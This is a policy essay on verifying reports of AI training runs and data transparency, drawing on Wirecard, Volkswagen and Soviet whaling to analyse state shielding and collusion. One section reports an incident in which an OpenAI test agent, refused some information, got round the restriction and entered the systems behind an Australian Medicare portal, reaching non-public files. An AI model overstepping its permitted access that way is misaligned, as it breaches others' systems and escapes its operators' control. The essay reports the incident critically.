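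Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The Commission couldn't enforce this duty for the first year. In December 2025, the think tank Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) looked at what OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral had published with their latest models. Each had given a short general description that fell far short of what the template requires. OpenAI's covered public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers in a single sentence. All three companies had signed a code of practice that includes the duty to publish a summary.

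A few months later, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reviewed five of the few summaries that developers had published. Four met their standard, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model did not. They found no published summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They argue that if small research teams can fill in the template, well-funded companies can too.

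That argument addresses cost but not secrecy. Much of the good work came from open-source developers, who have less to lose by describing their data than a company that keeps it private. Both articles also come from campaigners for more transparency. Open Future argues that a proper summary would reveal no trade secrets, because the large developers all draw on much the same public material. It suspects that the companies were using the year without enforcement to buy time, each waiting for another to publish first. This is plausible, but it is an outsider's guess about their motives.

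The episode fits the deterrence formula, since the legal penalty was zero for a year and the AI Office sent requests to companies with missing summaries only after that year ended. Developers might still disclose more to a confidential body than to the public, because rivals and copyright lawyers can read a published summary.

A missing summary is also easy to notice, because everyone knows the model exists, but an incomplete one is much harder to expose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can retain a document from its training data without ever reproducing it, so an outsider can't establish the full contents of the data by questioning the model. Some statistical tests can show that a developer left out a particular document, but the tester has to know which document to look for. Shen and colleagues suggest that the push to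 check a disclosure may have to come from data vendors, data workers or consumers who know it is wrong, and who would in effect be second reporters.

#### The Medicare notification

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing websites by itself, and had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that when the agent was refused some of the information, it got round the restriction and entered the systems behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, though the government believes it saw no personal information.

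The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, 30 days after that, on 10 September. The total delay was 84 days. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws.

OpenAI attributed the last 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This explanation has some merit, because a company that reports too early may wrongly blame its own system or send officials to the wrong agency. OpenAI also found the breach through its own review of unintended model behaviour and then reported it, so it was not trying to hide the breach for good. But it could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the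 delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

A dual-channel scheme for training runs could reduce this kind of delay by setting a reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an error or an unreported run. The developer would send a brief notice within a few days and could correct it without penalty while it investigated. Without such a rule, a developer that says it is "still investigating" may be working carefully or deliberately stalling, and the body has no good way to tell which.

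A second report, filed by the government, would have helped Australia only if officials had noticed the breach themselves. Neither TechRadar nor ITPro reports that they knew of it before OpenAI's email, so any government report until then would have been blank. Services Australia then added to the delay by taking five days to pass OpenAI's report to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays in Canberra.

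## Why would a government shield its own developers?

Australia's government had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, a foreign company whose agent had breached one of its systems. A government may want to protect a developer it regards as its own. It could leave one of the company's runs out of its filing, report the run late or understate its size, and the international body might struggle to distinguish any of this from incompetence. There are no such filings to study yet, so the best evidence comes from official inquiries into two German companies, the payments firm Wirecard and the carmaker Volkswagen.

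### What a government stands to gain

Money is the simplest motive. The few companies that can build leading AI models may earn economic rents (profits above what a competitive market would allow), and their home country shares in these through taxes, wages and investment. Sometimes the state is also an owner, so it loses money when it exposes the company. The German state of Lower Saxony, for example, holds a fifth of Volkswagen's voting rights. In 2017 its premier, Stephan Weil, denied a newspaper report that he had softened a speech about the emissions scandal at Volkswagen's request, according to The Star's *German state premier on defensive over close ties with VW* (2017).

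A government may also want the military advantages of powerful AI, and a filing could reveal to rivals how far its best developer has got. It might prefer that every country report honestly but expect others to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust others to do the same. The argument is weaker for reporting alone, because a filing doesn't slow a training run unless it triggers an inspection or a limit.

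Officials also have reputations to protect. A regulator that reports a hidden run six months late has to explain why it didn't notice the run sooner, and it can avoid that by staying silent.

A government that depends on a company for information has a further reason to stay on good terms with it. *Report on the inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (Gieseke and Gerbrandy, 2017) presents a European Parliament committee's findings on the Volkswagen affair. Over half the participants in the working group that developed the EU's road tests for cars came from carmakers and related industries, partly because the European Commission lacked technical expertise. Officials who oversee AI could easily be in the same position, since many of the people who understand large training runs work for developers.

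### Ways to shield a developer

| Method | What the government does | Innocent explanation | What a truthful developer's filing would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a run it knows about | Officials missed the run | The run, with dates and a site |
| Delay | Reports the run after the model's release | Officials were still checking | How long the state took |
| Narrow legal interpretation | Counts only part of the computation, so the run falls below the threshold | The rule is unclear | The parts the state left out |
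| Secrecy classification | Declares the run or site a military secret | The work really is military | The run, unless the secrecy order also binds the developer |

Omission is the riskiest of these for the government, because it is hard to defend if someone produces evidence that officials knew. A narrow interpretation is safer, since the government can publish its reasoning and call the dispute a legal one. Secrecy may be the most effective, because it can silence the developer as well as the state.

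A government can also protect its companies earlier, when countries negotiate the rules. The EU limit for nitrogen oxides from new diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometre, but the first version of the road test allowed 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. Gieseke and Gerbrandy write that the allowance went beyond measurement error to satisfy governments and carmakers who wanted more leniency. Some governments took one position in public and another in the committee that decided the matter. Similarly, a country might argue for leaving reinforcement learning out of the FLOP count because its leading developer relied on it. Both filings could then be accurate under the agreed rule, and comparing them would not reveal the omitted compute.

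### When the state shields and the developer tells the truth

If a developer reports a run that its government deliberately leaves out, the body still has the developer's entry, with dates, a site and a number of chips, and can ask the government why it did not file a matching one. If only states filed, the body would never see the run.

The government might say that it missed the run, which would be hard to disprove for a single run. A pattern across many runs would be stronger evidence. In the earlier example, developers reported 40 runs and the state missed 10 of them. Suppose one company carried out 10 of the 40 runs, including six of those the state missed. If the state missed runs at random, usually two or three of them would belong to that company, and the chance of six or more would be less than 1%. This still doesn't prove favouritism. The company may use smaller sites than its competitors,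 or train abroad, so the body would need to compare it with companies whose runs are about equally hard to detect.

Differences in reported size can also be informative. If the state reports 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the developer reports 1.1 × 10²⁶, which puts the run over a threshold, the developer's figure is somewhat more credible because the developer accepted duties it could have avoided by reporting a lower one. A company might occasionally exaggerate to impress investors, but it gains little by doing so in a confidential filing.

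The second channel should also discourage shielding. Suppose foreign intelligence services would expose an omitted run 10% of the time, and officials think there is a 50% chance the developer will file truthfully. If the two are independent, the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 55%.

Reasonable doubt that the developer will stay silent is enough to make omitting a run much riskier for the government. To hide the run anyway, the government must either persuade the developer to omit it too, which would make the false filing coordinated rather than one-sided, or forbid the developer to file.

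#### Why a developer might file anyway

A developer that hides a training run takes on legal risk of its own. If it sells in the EU and has notified the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, omitting the same run from another filing creates a contradiction that two authorities could discover. A new administration might also disclose what the old one hid, and the company would still have signed the false filing. Its engineers know how large the run was, and some of them may object. If the developer suspects that its government is shielding a competitor, it would be better off if everyone reported accurately.

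These reasons may not be enough if the government is also a major customer. It can cancel contracts, refuse permits or threaten to prosecute the developer for revealing secrets. An agreement would therefore need to require each state to let developers file directly and to forbid retaliation against those that do. States should also have to declare any secrecy exemptions openly.

The two German precedents are mainly evidence of how officials behave once an outsider accuses an important domestic company. They don't cover the situation here, in which a company tells its regulator the truth and officials hide it.

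### Wirecard: a regulator turns on the critics

Wirecard joined the DAX, Germany's leading share index, in September 2018. On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicions that an executive at its Singapore business had used forged contracts. Two days later BaFin, the financial regulator, began investigating whether people were manipulating Wirecard's share price in connection with the reports. On 18 February it banned short selling of the shares for two months. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they profit if a company's problems come out. On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several market participants and two journalists.

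In June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later. This chronology comes from the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national financial regulators in the EU.

BaFin had acted against the critics on thin evidence. Almost two months before the criminal complaint, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had reviewed more than half of the trading and found no clear sign of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin could see more trading data than the unit, so it might have had other grounds. Documents seen by Reuters show that on Friday 15 February, prosecutors emailed BaFin a sworn statement that Wirecard's own lawyers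 had used to support a legal complaint. BaFin announced the ban the following Monday. The NZ Herald reports that Germany's central bank had misgivings about the ban. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case against the journalists after finding no evidence of collusion with investors.

The ban also made Wirecard's claim that its critics were manipulating the shares more believable. An AI regulator could do something similar by investigating an engineer for leaking after the engineer told a newspaper that a training run was twice its declared size.

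Even so, BaFin didn't consistently protect Wirecard. Three days before the short-selling ban, it asked the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a separate organisation that did the first-stage checks of company accounts in Germany, to examine Wirecard's half-year report. On 2 June 2020, before the missing money came to light, BaFin filed a criminal complaint against Wirecard for misleading investors. ESMA, which had much less reason than Berlin to protect a German company, had also given the ban a positive opinion.

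#### Was it favouritism?

ESMA concluded that both BaFin and FREP had enough skilled staff for the case. Their problems were limited powers and poor communication. BaFin could take over an examination only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, and FREP told it too little to judge that work. Confidentiality rules sometimes kept the two from sharing information. Inside BaFin, the team responsible for company accounts was unaware of some press reports about Wirecard, including ones that had caused a sharp fall in the share price.

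ESMA found a "heightened risk" of political influence but no concrete evidence that the finance ministry had steered BaFin. BaFin had reported to the ministry in unprecedented detail, mostly on its own initiative and sometimes before acting, so the ministry could have objected to some steps before BaFin took them. But ESMA received no full record of telephone calls between the two, where informal pressure would most likely have occurred. Its review also concentrated on the supervision of company accounts, so it didn't properly examine the short-selling ban or the complaint against the journalists, the two actions that look most like favouritism.

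In a 675-page draft on the parliamentary inquiry, German opposition lawmakers held the finance minister, Olaf Scholz, politically responsible for BaFin's failure (Euronews, 2021). Matthias Hauer, a lawmaker from Angela Merkel's bloc, said the ministry should have stepped in over the ban (Insurance Journal, 2021). Scholz was running for chancellor that autumn, so his opponents had a political motive to blame him. Merkel also faced questions about whether she had lobbied for Wirecard on a visit to China in 2019. She told the inquiry that the company had received no special treatment (MarketBeat, *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe*, 2021).

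The evidence indicates that officials seriously misjudged Wirecard in its favour. It doesn't establish that they knew the accounts were false, which deliberate shielding would require. An official deceived by a fraudulent company can do as much damage as one who knowingly protects it, but more independent evidence might change the deceived official's mind.

### Volkswagen: what changed after the scandal broke

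A carmaker that wants to sell a model in the EU needs approval from one national authority, and that approval is valid in every member state. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised laboratory tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European authorities had approved the cars without noticing the software.

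Weak capacity explains much of the authorities' failure before the scandal. Gieseke and Gerbrandy found that no authority in the EU had searched for such software. Carmakers often ran the approval tests in their own laboratories under outside supervision, because the authorities lacked the resources to run them. Officials also couldn't inspect the software's source code. The failures were too widespread for German favouritism to be the main cause. Luxembourg, which has no large car industry to protect, had also approved Volkswagen cars.

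Limited capacity does not fully excuse the authorities. Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg, at least, had evidence that emission controls were responding to test conditions instead of ordinary driving. Approval authorities also competed for business, and a carmaker could in principle choose the one with the lowest fees and the most flexible reading of the rules. An authority could therefore have a financial reason to be lenient towards companies from any country.

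After September 2015, authorities could no longer plausibly claim ignorance. Several governments ran new tests, and their published results suggested that most diesel cars performed better in the laboratory than on the road because of how manufacturers had set up the controls. By the time of the committee's report in March 2017, no EU country had fined a carmaker or withdrawn an approval over the affair. Apart from the Volkswagen models already known, no authority had concluded that a car it had approved contained illegal software. In the only other case, the German authority, the KBA, identified possible illegal software in a car that Italy had approved. Italy disagreed, and the dispute went to mediation. This is only one case, but it is consistent with authorities finding it easier to criticise a car that another country had approved.

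#### How the KBA treated German companies

The KBA's original report on one Porsche model mentioned a "defeat device", the legal term for such software, but the final version called it a change in the emissions performance of the exhaust system. Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Motor Transport Authority sugarcoated investigation reports* (2017) reports the newspaper Bild's claim that the KBA changed the wording after Porsche intervened. The transport ministry said that technical discussions with manufacturers were standard and necessary. In December 2016, it had also emerged that the government's Volkswagen commission had removed sensitive passages from a report on diesel emissions, according to Firstpost's *German Federal Motor authority censored the 'dieselgate' reports of domestic carmakers*.

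The ministry has a point, since a manufacturer can explain an odd reading that officials have misunderstood. It matters whether Porsche supplied new technical evidence or merely objected to the term, but the press accounts leave this unclear. An AI body could reduce this uncertainty by keeping the state's first draft, the developer's comments and the final filing, and recording the reason for each change.

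According to the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, as summarised in Clean Energy Wire's *This is how thoughtful the transport minister treats companies*, the ministry also took more than two months to publish the damaging results of its own diesel tests. The ministry said it had been checking with carmakers whether the results were plausible. Its fact-finding committee and the KBA met industry representatives 46 times. Two months isn't obviously too long for a technical check, but the companies had a say in the results before the public saw them.

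The allegation most relevant to an international body is that Germany withheld information from the European Commission. In December 2016 the Commission alleged that Germany and the United Kingdom had broken the law by refusing to hand over all the technical data from their national investigations, which covered Volkswagen and other manufacturers, according to a Commission statement carried by Wired-Gov. This was the first step in a legal procedure, not a court finding. The Commission also opened cases against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for not applying their penalties to Volkswagen.

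Some evidence suggests that Germany was not shielding its carmakers. The German minister told the inquiry that Volkswagen had agreed to a voluntary recall because the KBA was about to withdraw its approval. Germany also wasn't among the 11 countries that Gieseke and Gerbrandy named as strongly opposing stricter limits in the road test, which included Italy, France and Spain. And the ministry eventually published results that embarrassed the country's own industry.

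The case for favouritism is stronger for Volkswagen than for Wirecard, because German officials had the evidence and had still imposed no penalties by March 2017. But the case is mostly about leniency. American officials first exposed the software, and a German campaign group called this "embarrassing", according to Quartz's *Germany’s diesel scandal shines a light on how cozy the government is*. A foreign government with its own measurements had little reason to protect Volkswagen, and the same would apply to a foreign government with its own evidence about an AI developer.

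### Do governments protect their AI companies?

The strongest sign that governments are protective of their developers is their reluctance to regulate them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers both seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the other country. When he signed the voluntary White House accord with six AI firms in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The evidence for China is older and less direct. It concerns proposals for regulation and doesn't show how officials in Beijing would report on a Chinese company to a foreign body.

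A government might impose few duties on its developers and still report their training runs accurately, so light regulation isn't the same as shielding. The more immediate danger is that it will choose to collect too little information and so lack the capacity to file a useful report.

The US government has also been openly hostile to one of its leading developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen restrictions on using its models in autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Trump and the defence secretary set out a six-month phase-out of Anthropic's tools in government. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

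The dispute counts against the idea that governments automatically protect their national champions. But it fits the military motive rather well, because the company had refused something the Pentagon wanted. A government might shield developers that help its armed forces and be much less protective of those that don't. A developer that filed a report its government wanted to suppress could risk similar treatment.

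Relations with the rest of the government were better. By May, Anthropic and the four other leading American developers had all agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Because of these tests, officials don't rely solely on the companies for information, although the tests measure what a model can do and not how much computation went into it. It is unclear how many results the government would publish if they embarrassed an American company.

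CAISI's independence is also uncertain. It has no permanent legal basis, and one director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. If such an agency prepared the state's filing, other countries might doubt its figures for developers, whether friends or opponents of the administration.

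### Could a government exaggerate a company's activity?

A government that dislikes a developer could overstate its training runs to bring it under stricter rules. Nothing suggests that the US government has falsified technical data about Anthropic. But the supply chain designation shows that a government may use its security powers against a domestic developer during a dispute over policy. Similarly, BaFin accused Wirecard's critics of manipulation, but prosecutors found no evidence of collusion.

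A government could exaggerate a figure without lying outright. In the earlier example of 50,000 chips running for 50 days, the state's figure was below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if officials assumed 30% utilisation and above it if they assumed 50%. They could use the lower assumption for a company they like and the higher one for a company they don't, and each filing would look reasonable by itself. The body could catch this by comparing the assumptions a government makes for different companies, or prevent it by applying one range to everyone.

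A government would find it harder to convince other countries of an invented run, because it would have to name a site and dates that they could check. It could more easily claim that the developer was training a model at a real site that serves customers.

Dual-channel reporting gives the company some protection. If only the state filed, the body would have the exaggerated figure and no competing account. By filing too, the company can report its chip count, its dates and how it calculated its total before anyone accuses it. The body still can't assume the company is right, since a developer that had hidden a run would also deny it and might claim that the government was persecuting it.

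## What if a developer and its government agree on a false filing?

A developer and a government that both want to hide a training run can settle their story before either of them files. They leave out the same run, or agree on the same low figure, and the international body receives two accounts that match. No coordinated false filing about an AI training run is publicly known, but the possibility is probably the most serious objection to dual-channel reporting. The objection has four premises:

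1. The state controls the law the developer lives under, so it can reward the developer for lying and punish it for telling the truth.
2. Both may gain from concealment.
3. They can agree on their figures in advance and make them match as closely as they like.
4. The body takes a match as confirmation.

If all four hold, the second filing does harm, because it makes the body more confident in a false account.

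Every government has some power over the developers on its territory, though less over those with offices, customers and data centres abroad. It is less common for a government and a developer to both gain from a false filing. A government may badly want to hide a military training run but have no reason to lie about a commercial chatbot. The two can easily submit matching figures, but those figures must also fit what outsiders can see, such as the size of the site.

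The body decides how much weight to give a match. In the earlier example, one filing in ten was false, and a match with an independent state figure lowered the chance of a false filing to about 1%. If half of the false filings are instead coordinated and always match, then out of 100 runs, the matches include about 85.5 honest pairs, 0.5 one-sided false filings and all five coordinated ones. So 5.5 of 91 matches, or 6%, are false. If every false filing is coordinated, the figure rises to 10.5%, slightly above the 10% before the comparison, because some honest pairs fail to match and drop out of the total.

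### Agreement, compulsion and ownership

A developer and a state can end up submitting matching false filings in three ways. One is a voluntary agreement, in which both expect to gain and either could refuse. Such an agreement may break down when a new government takes office or the developer falls out with the current one.

The state may legally compel the developer to leave out a run, perhaps by classifying the run. The developer may not want to lie and might tell the truth if it could do so safely.

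If a government owns the developer, it controls both filings and doesn't need to persuade or compel anyone to agree to a false one. The best-documented precedent, Soviet whaling, involved a state-owned industry.

### How the Soviet Union hid its whaling

Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), set up under a 1946 treaty, had to report every whale they caught to a statistics bureau. Each factory ship, which processed the catch at sea, also had to carry a national inspector to enforce the rules. On Soviet ships, the ministry that ran the whaling fleets appointed and paid the inspector. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reconstructs what happened from formerly secret reports and interviews with whalers and biologists.

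During the season, the inspector and an official called the Engineer of Whaling "cleaned" the records every day or week. They deleted protected species or replaced them with legal ones, and removed calves, nursing mothers and undersized whales. They edited the data again at the end of the season and sent it to Moscow, where the ministry coordinated the fleets' figures before submitting them. (One former inspector recalled that fleets sometimes sent false data to the bureau directly.)

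The inspectors had conflicting orders. A 1967 report gives their main task as "assisting with fulfilment of the State plan targets" and reducing violations. Crews earned a 25% bonus for meeting a target, and inspectors could do little to counter that incentive. In 1968 one fleet's inspector reported 869 illegal catches, but the ministry levied only 91 fines, on 21 people, totalling 1,540 roubles. The fines averaged about 73 roubles per person, while a 25% bonus on the average salary in one fleet would have been worth 900 roubles a year.

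Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that the Soviet Union killed 534,119 whales and failed to report 178,726 of them, a third of the total. Other counts of the unreported whales differ slightly. A table in the same paper implies 177,130, and Ivashchenko and Clapham (2015), in *What's the catch?*, give 178,811. The Antarctic figures show how uneven the falsification was:

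| Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm whales | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Southern right whales | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin whales | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species | 185,768 | 338,336 |

The fleets reported about 8,000 more fin whales than they caught, perhaps to account for oil that came from protected species. A developer and a state would have a similar problem, since their agreed figures would have to match the electricity a site used and the abilities of any model the developer released.

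#### How the true figures came out

The Soviet system needed accurate records for its own planning and research, so it kept a true set of figures alongside the false one. The state classified the true figures, and revealing them was a crime. In November 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to the Russian president, told a scientific conference about the illegal catches, which had begun 45 years earlier.

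Much of the detail survived because individuals broke the rules. Officials normally burned the records of individual whales after a few months, but a biologist, Dmitry Tormosov, secretly kept more than 57,000 of them, covering 15 years of one fleet's work. Other reports turned up in Russian archives. An AI developer needs accurate computing logs to run its training, so a true record would probably exist even if the developer and its government lied about a run together, but somebody would have to keep it and be able to hand it over.

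Foreigners had suspected for decades that the Soviet Union was misreporting its whaling catches. It ran four Antarctic fleets when two could have caught its whole quota. Soviet ships returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but said they had found them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia collapsed so fast in the early 1960s that large illegal catches were the only plausible explanation. Norwegian whalers accused the Soviets at meetings in Norway, but Norway didn't raise the charge at the IWC because it feared the Soviets would leave. The treaty also had no procedure for reporting another country's violations, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham. Outside evidence of a false filing is of limited use if the rules don't let the oversight body consider it.

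#### What international observers changed

Norway proposed putting international observers on factory ships in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union helped delay the scheme until 1972, at one point insisting that observers on its ships come only from communist countries. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60% of the whales killed by the country's Antarctic fleets were taken in breach of the rules, and observers would put an end to those catches.

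Large-scale unrestricted Soviet whaling stopped once the observers arrived, but some falsification continued. Crews on at least one fleet would kill three minke whales and record two larger ones. The observers on Soviet ships were Japanese, and Japan was buying Soviet whale meat, so some had an interest in ignoring violations. Officers also invited observers to a cabin for food and vodka while crews brought illegally caught whales aboard.

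Japan had also falsified its whaling figures. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the lengths of female sperm whales in Japan's official reports with the true records of a Soviet fleet that hunted in similar waters. Before 1972, when the legal minimum was 11.6 metres, Japan reported that 98.1% of its 5,799 females met it, compared with 2.8% of the Soviet fleet's 5,536. After 1972, the share of Japan's females reported to be at least 11.6 metres long fell to 9.1%.

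The Soviet records are strong evidence that Japan's earlier lengths were false. It is less clear that observers caused the fall after 1972, because the IWC lowered the minimum length to 9.2 metres that year, which left whalers little reason to report a 10-metre whale as 11.6 metres.

Japan's figures also looked wrong by themselves, because 88.5% of the females were reported to be between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long. A body could likewise look for training runs that cluster just below a threshold, even if each developer's filing matches its government's, though it would have far fewer cases to work with.

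### Why a supervisor joins in the lie

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) sets out economists' standard model of collusion between a supervisor and the party being supervised. The model has a principal (such as a company's owner), an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who sometimes finds evidence that the work is easier than the agent claims. The supervisor can hide the evidence but can't forge it, so the agent has a reason to pay for her silence. The owner can prevent the deal by paying her at least as much for the evidence as the agent could offer her to hide it.

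In AI reporting, the international body corresponds to the owner, the state to the supervisor and the developer to the agent. Suppose hiding a run is worth $50 million to the developer, which can only repay the government indirectly, such as by building a data centre in a minister's region. If a fifth of the value is lost by repaying this way, the favour is worth at most $40 million to the government, so a reward of just over $40 million for reporting the run would be worth more.

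Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between agreeing with a supervisor to misreport what she found and paying her not to look at all. The second kind of collusion would be hard to recognise in AI reporting, because a government that never installs a power meter can truthfully say that it knows only what the developer told it. They find that the owner in their model can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply, which is a reason to base the state's filing on evidence that costs little to collect.

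In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993), Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée model a firm with an internal auditor who might collude and an external auditor who costs more but doesn't collude. The owner can use the external auditor only some of the time, since the risk of a visit may be enough to keep the internal auditor honest. Occasional inspections by the international body could have the same effect on a government.

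The theory assumes that the owner sets the supervisor's pay and can enforce the contract. An international body has no such power over a government, and may have to ask that government for funding. It would also be hard to offer a government enough money to give up a military advantage. The models are therefore more useful for showing why a developer and its government would keep to a deal than for setting a reward.

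### When joint concealment is stable

In an invented example, a developer and its government each gain 10 from hiding a training run if nobody finds out, and each lose 20 if somebody does. When both hide it, outsiders discover it 20% of the time, so each gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. When only one hides it, the other's filing exposes the lie.

| | State hides the run | State reports the run |
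|---|---|---|
| Developer hides the run | 4 for each | Developer −20, state 0 |
| Developer reports the run | Developer 0, state −20 | 0 for each |

Joint concealment is stable, because a party that expects the other to hide the run gets 4 by hiding it too and nothing by reporting it. It also requires a lot of trust. If *p* is the chance that the other party will keep quiet, hiding the run pays only when

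4*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* must be above 83%. A developer that sees a one-in-four chance of a new government opening the files would do better to report.

If the body pays 6 to a party that reports a run the other has hidden, reporting yields 6 and hiding yields 4, so joint concealment is no longer stable. Any reward above 4 has this effect.

The result changes if the state can punish the developer, for example by cancelling contracts or prosecuting its managers. If the punishment lowers the developer's payoff by 15, reporting is worth 6 − 15 = −9 and the developer stays silent. The reward would have to exceed 19 for the developer to report. The state could claim the reward itself without fear of punishment, but a government that hides a run for military reasons may value secrecy at far more than 10.

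Raising the chance of outside discovery can deter a false filing without relying on either party to reveal it. If outsiders find hidden runs more than a third of the time, joint concealment is no longer worthwhile for the developer or the government.

### Leniency and separate penalties

The table assumes that a party that tells the truth is not penalized, so each filer must be penalized only for its own filing. If the body punished the developer and the state together whenever a hidden run was discovered, a developer that reported the run would lose 20 and so have an incentive to stay silent. A government might also repay its developer's fine, which would cancel the deterrent. It would be harder for the government to compensate the developer for lost access to foreign customers or chips.

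A developer that has already filed a false report must still answer for it. Leniency removes or reduces the penalty for a party that confesses before anyone catches it. Competition authorities use it against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has automatically spared a qualifying company from prosecution if it is the first to confess and does so before an investigation begins.

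Nathan Miller studied 20 years of US cases in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) and found that cartel discoveries rose around the time of the 1993 change, then fell below their earlier level. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. In a laboratory experiment, Maria Bigoni and colleagues found that leniency led to fewer cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Adding a reward for informers brought prices down to the competitive level (*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, 2012).

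These results do not apply well to a developer and its government. Members of a cartel are usually companies under the same law, and none of them can put another's managers in prison. A competition authority can also rely on courts. Leniency from an international body might help a developer that wants to end a voluntary agreement, but it would not protect the developer from its own state.

Relying on one party to confess could work better between companies than between a developer and its government. A cloud provider that helped a developer disguise a training run could confess before the developer did, as long as their government was not involved.

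### Whistleblowers when the state is the offender

Concealing a training run usually requires many people to stay silent. If 200 employees know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees, it falls to 18%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends heavily on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

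Soviet whaling is a reason to doubt the calculation. Whole crews saw the illegal catches, but no disclosure stopped them. Sailors went ashore abroad in groups of three or four that included an officer or a Communist Party member, and on the way home officials told crews how to answer questions about the catch. Ivashchenko and colleagues report that the state could take away the passport a sailor needed to work at sea. When all the witnesses face the same punishment, their decisions to speak are not independent, so adding witnesses raises the chance of disclosure much less than it would if they were.

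A legal right to report offers little protection when the government that grants it is complicit in the false filing. Protection would have to come from outside the country, through anonymous reporting channels, or through residence and money abroad for informants and their close family. Even these measures may mainly help people who can travel. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also proposes interviewing staff, which might reveal inconsistencies between their accounts. Employees would not have to decide to come forward, but a government with the power to punish them could also coach them on what to say.

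### Third lists

A third list is a record that neither the developer nor its government wrote. Its author should be someone whom the state can't punish and who doesn't profit from the concealment. The Japanese observers show why both conditions matter, since they were beyond the Soviet government's reach but some had a stake in its success. Nobody has tested lists from chip makers, cloud providers or host countries against a coordinated false filing, so any judgment of how well they meet these conditions rests on reasoning.

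| Author of the list | What it could reveal | When the state could suppress it | Possible stake in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Chips sold but missing from declared sites | The maker is domestic | The developer is a large customer |
| Cloud provider | Large blocks of rented computing | The provider is domestic, or owned by the developer | Same, plus its reputation for secrecy |
| State hosting the data centre | Sites, power use and dates | Never directly, but it could apply diplomatic pressure | Tax revenue, investment or an alliance |

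A government's ability to hide a false filing depends heavily on where the developer's chip suppliers are based. Washington could order Nvidia to withhold its American sales figures, but it has much less control over the Taiwanese factories that make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. A government whose developers use domestically made chips has fewer foreign records to worry about. Even a complete sales record wouldn't show what the chips were used for.

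Foreign observers need access as well as independence. *What's the catch?* quotes a former supervisor of US observers at Japanese whaling stations, who said that his two observers were sometimes at the wrong station, hundreds of miles from the catch, and were lucky to see half of a season's landings. Data centre inspectors could meet similar obstruction, so the body should record refused and delayed visits as evidence in their own right.

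Whale researchers have since found a way to check catches without boarding a ship, by testing the DNA of meat on sale. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that such surveys in Japan and Korea have repeatedly found species that whalers took illegally. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales* describes trade linking Japan with the United States and South Korea. The nearest AI equivalent is to test a released model from abroad and assess whether the declared computation could plausibly have produced it. The estimate would be rough, and the method would not work on a model that never left a government laboratory.

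### Which developers and states the method suits

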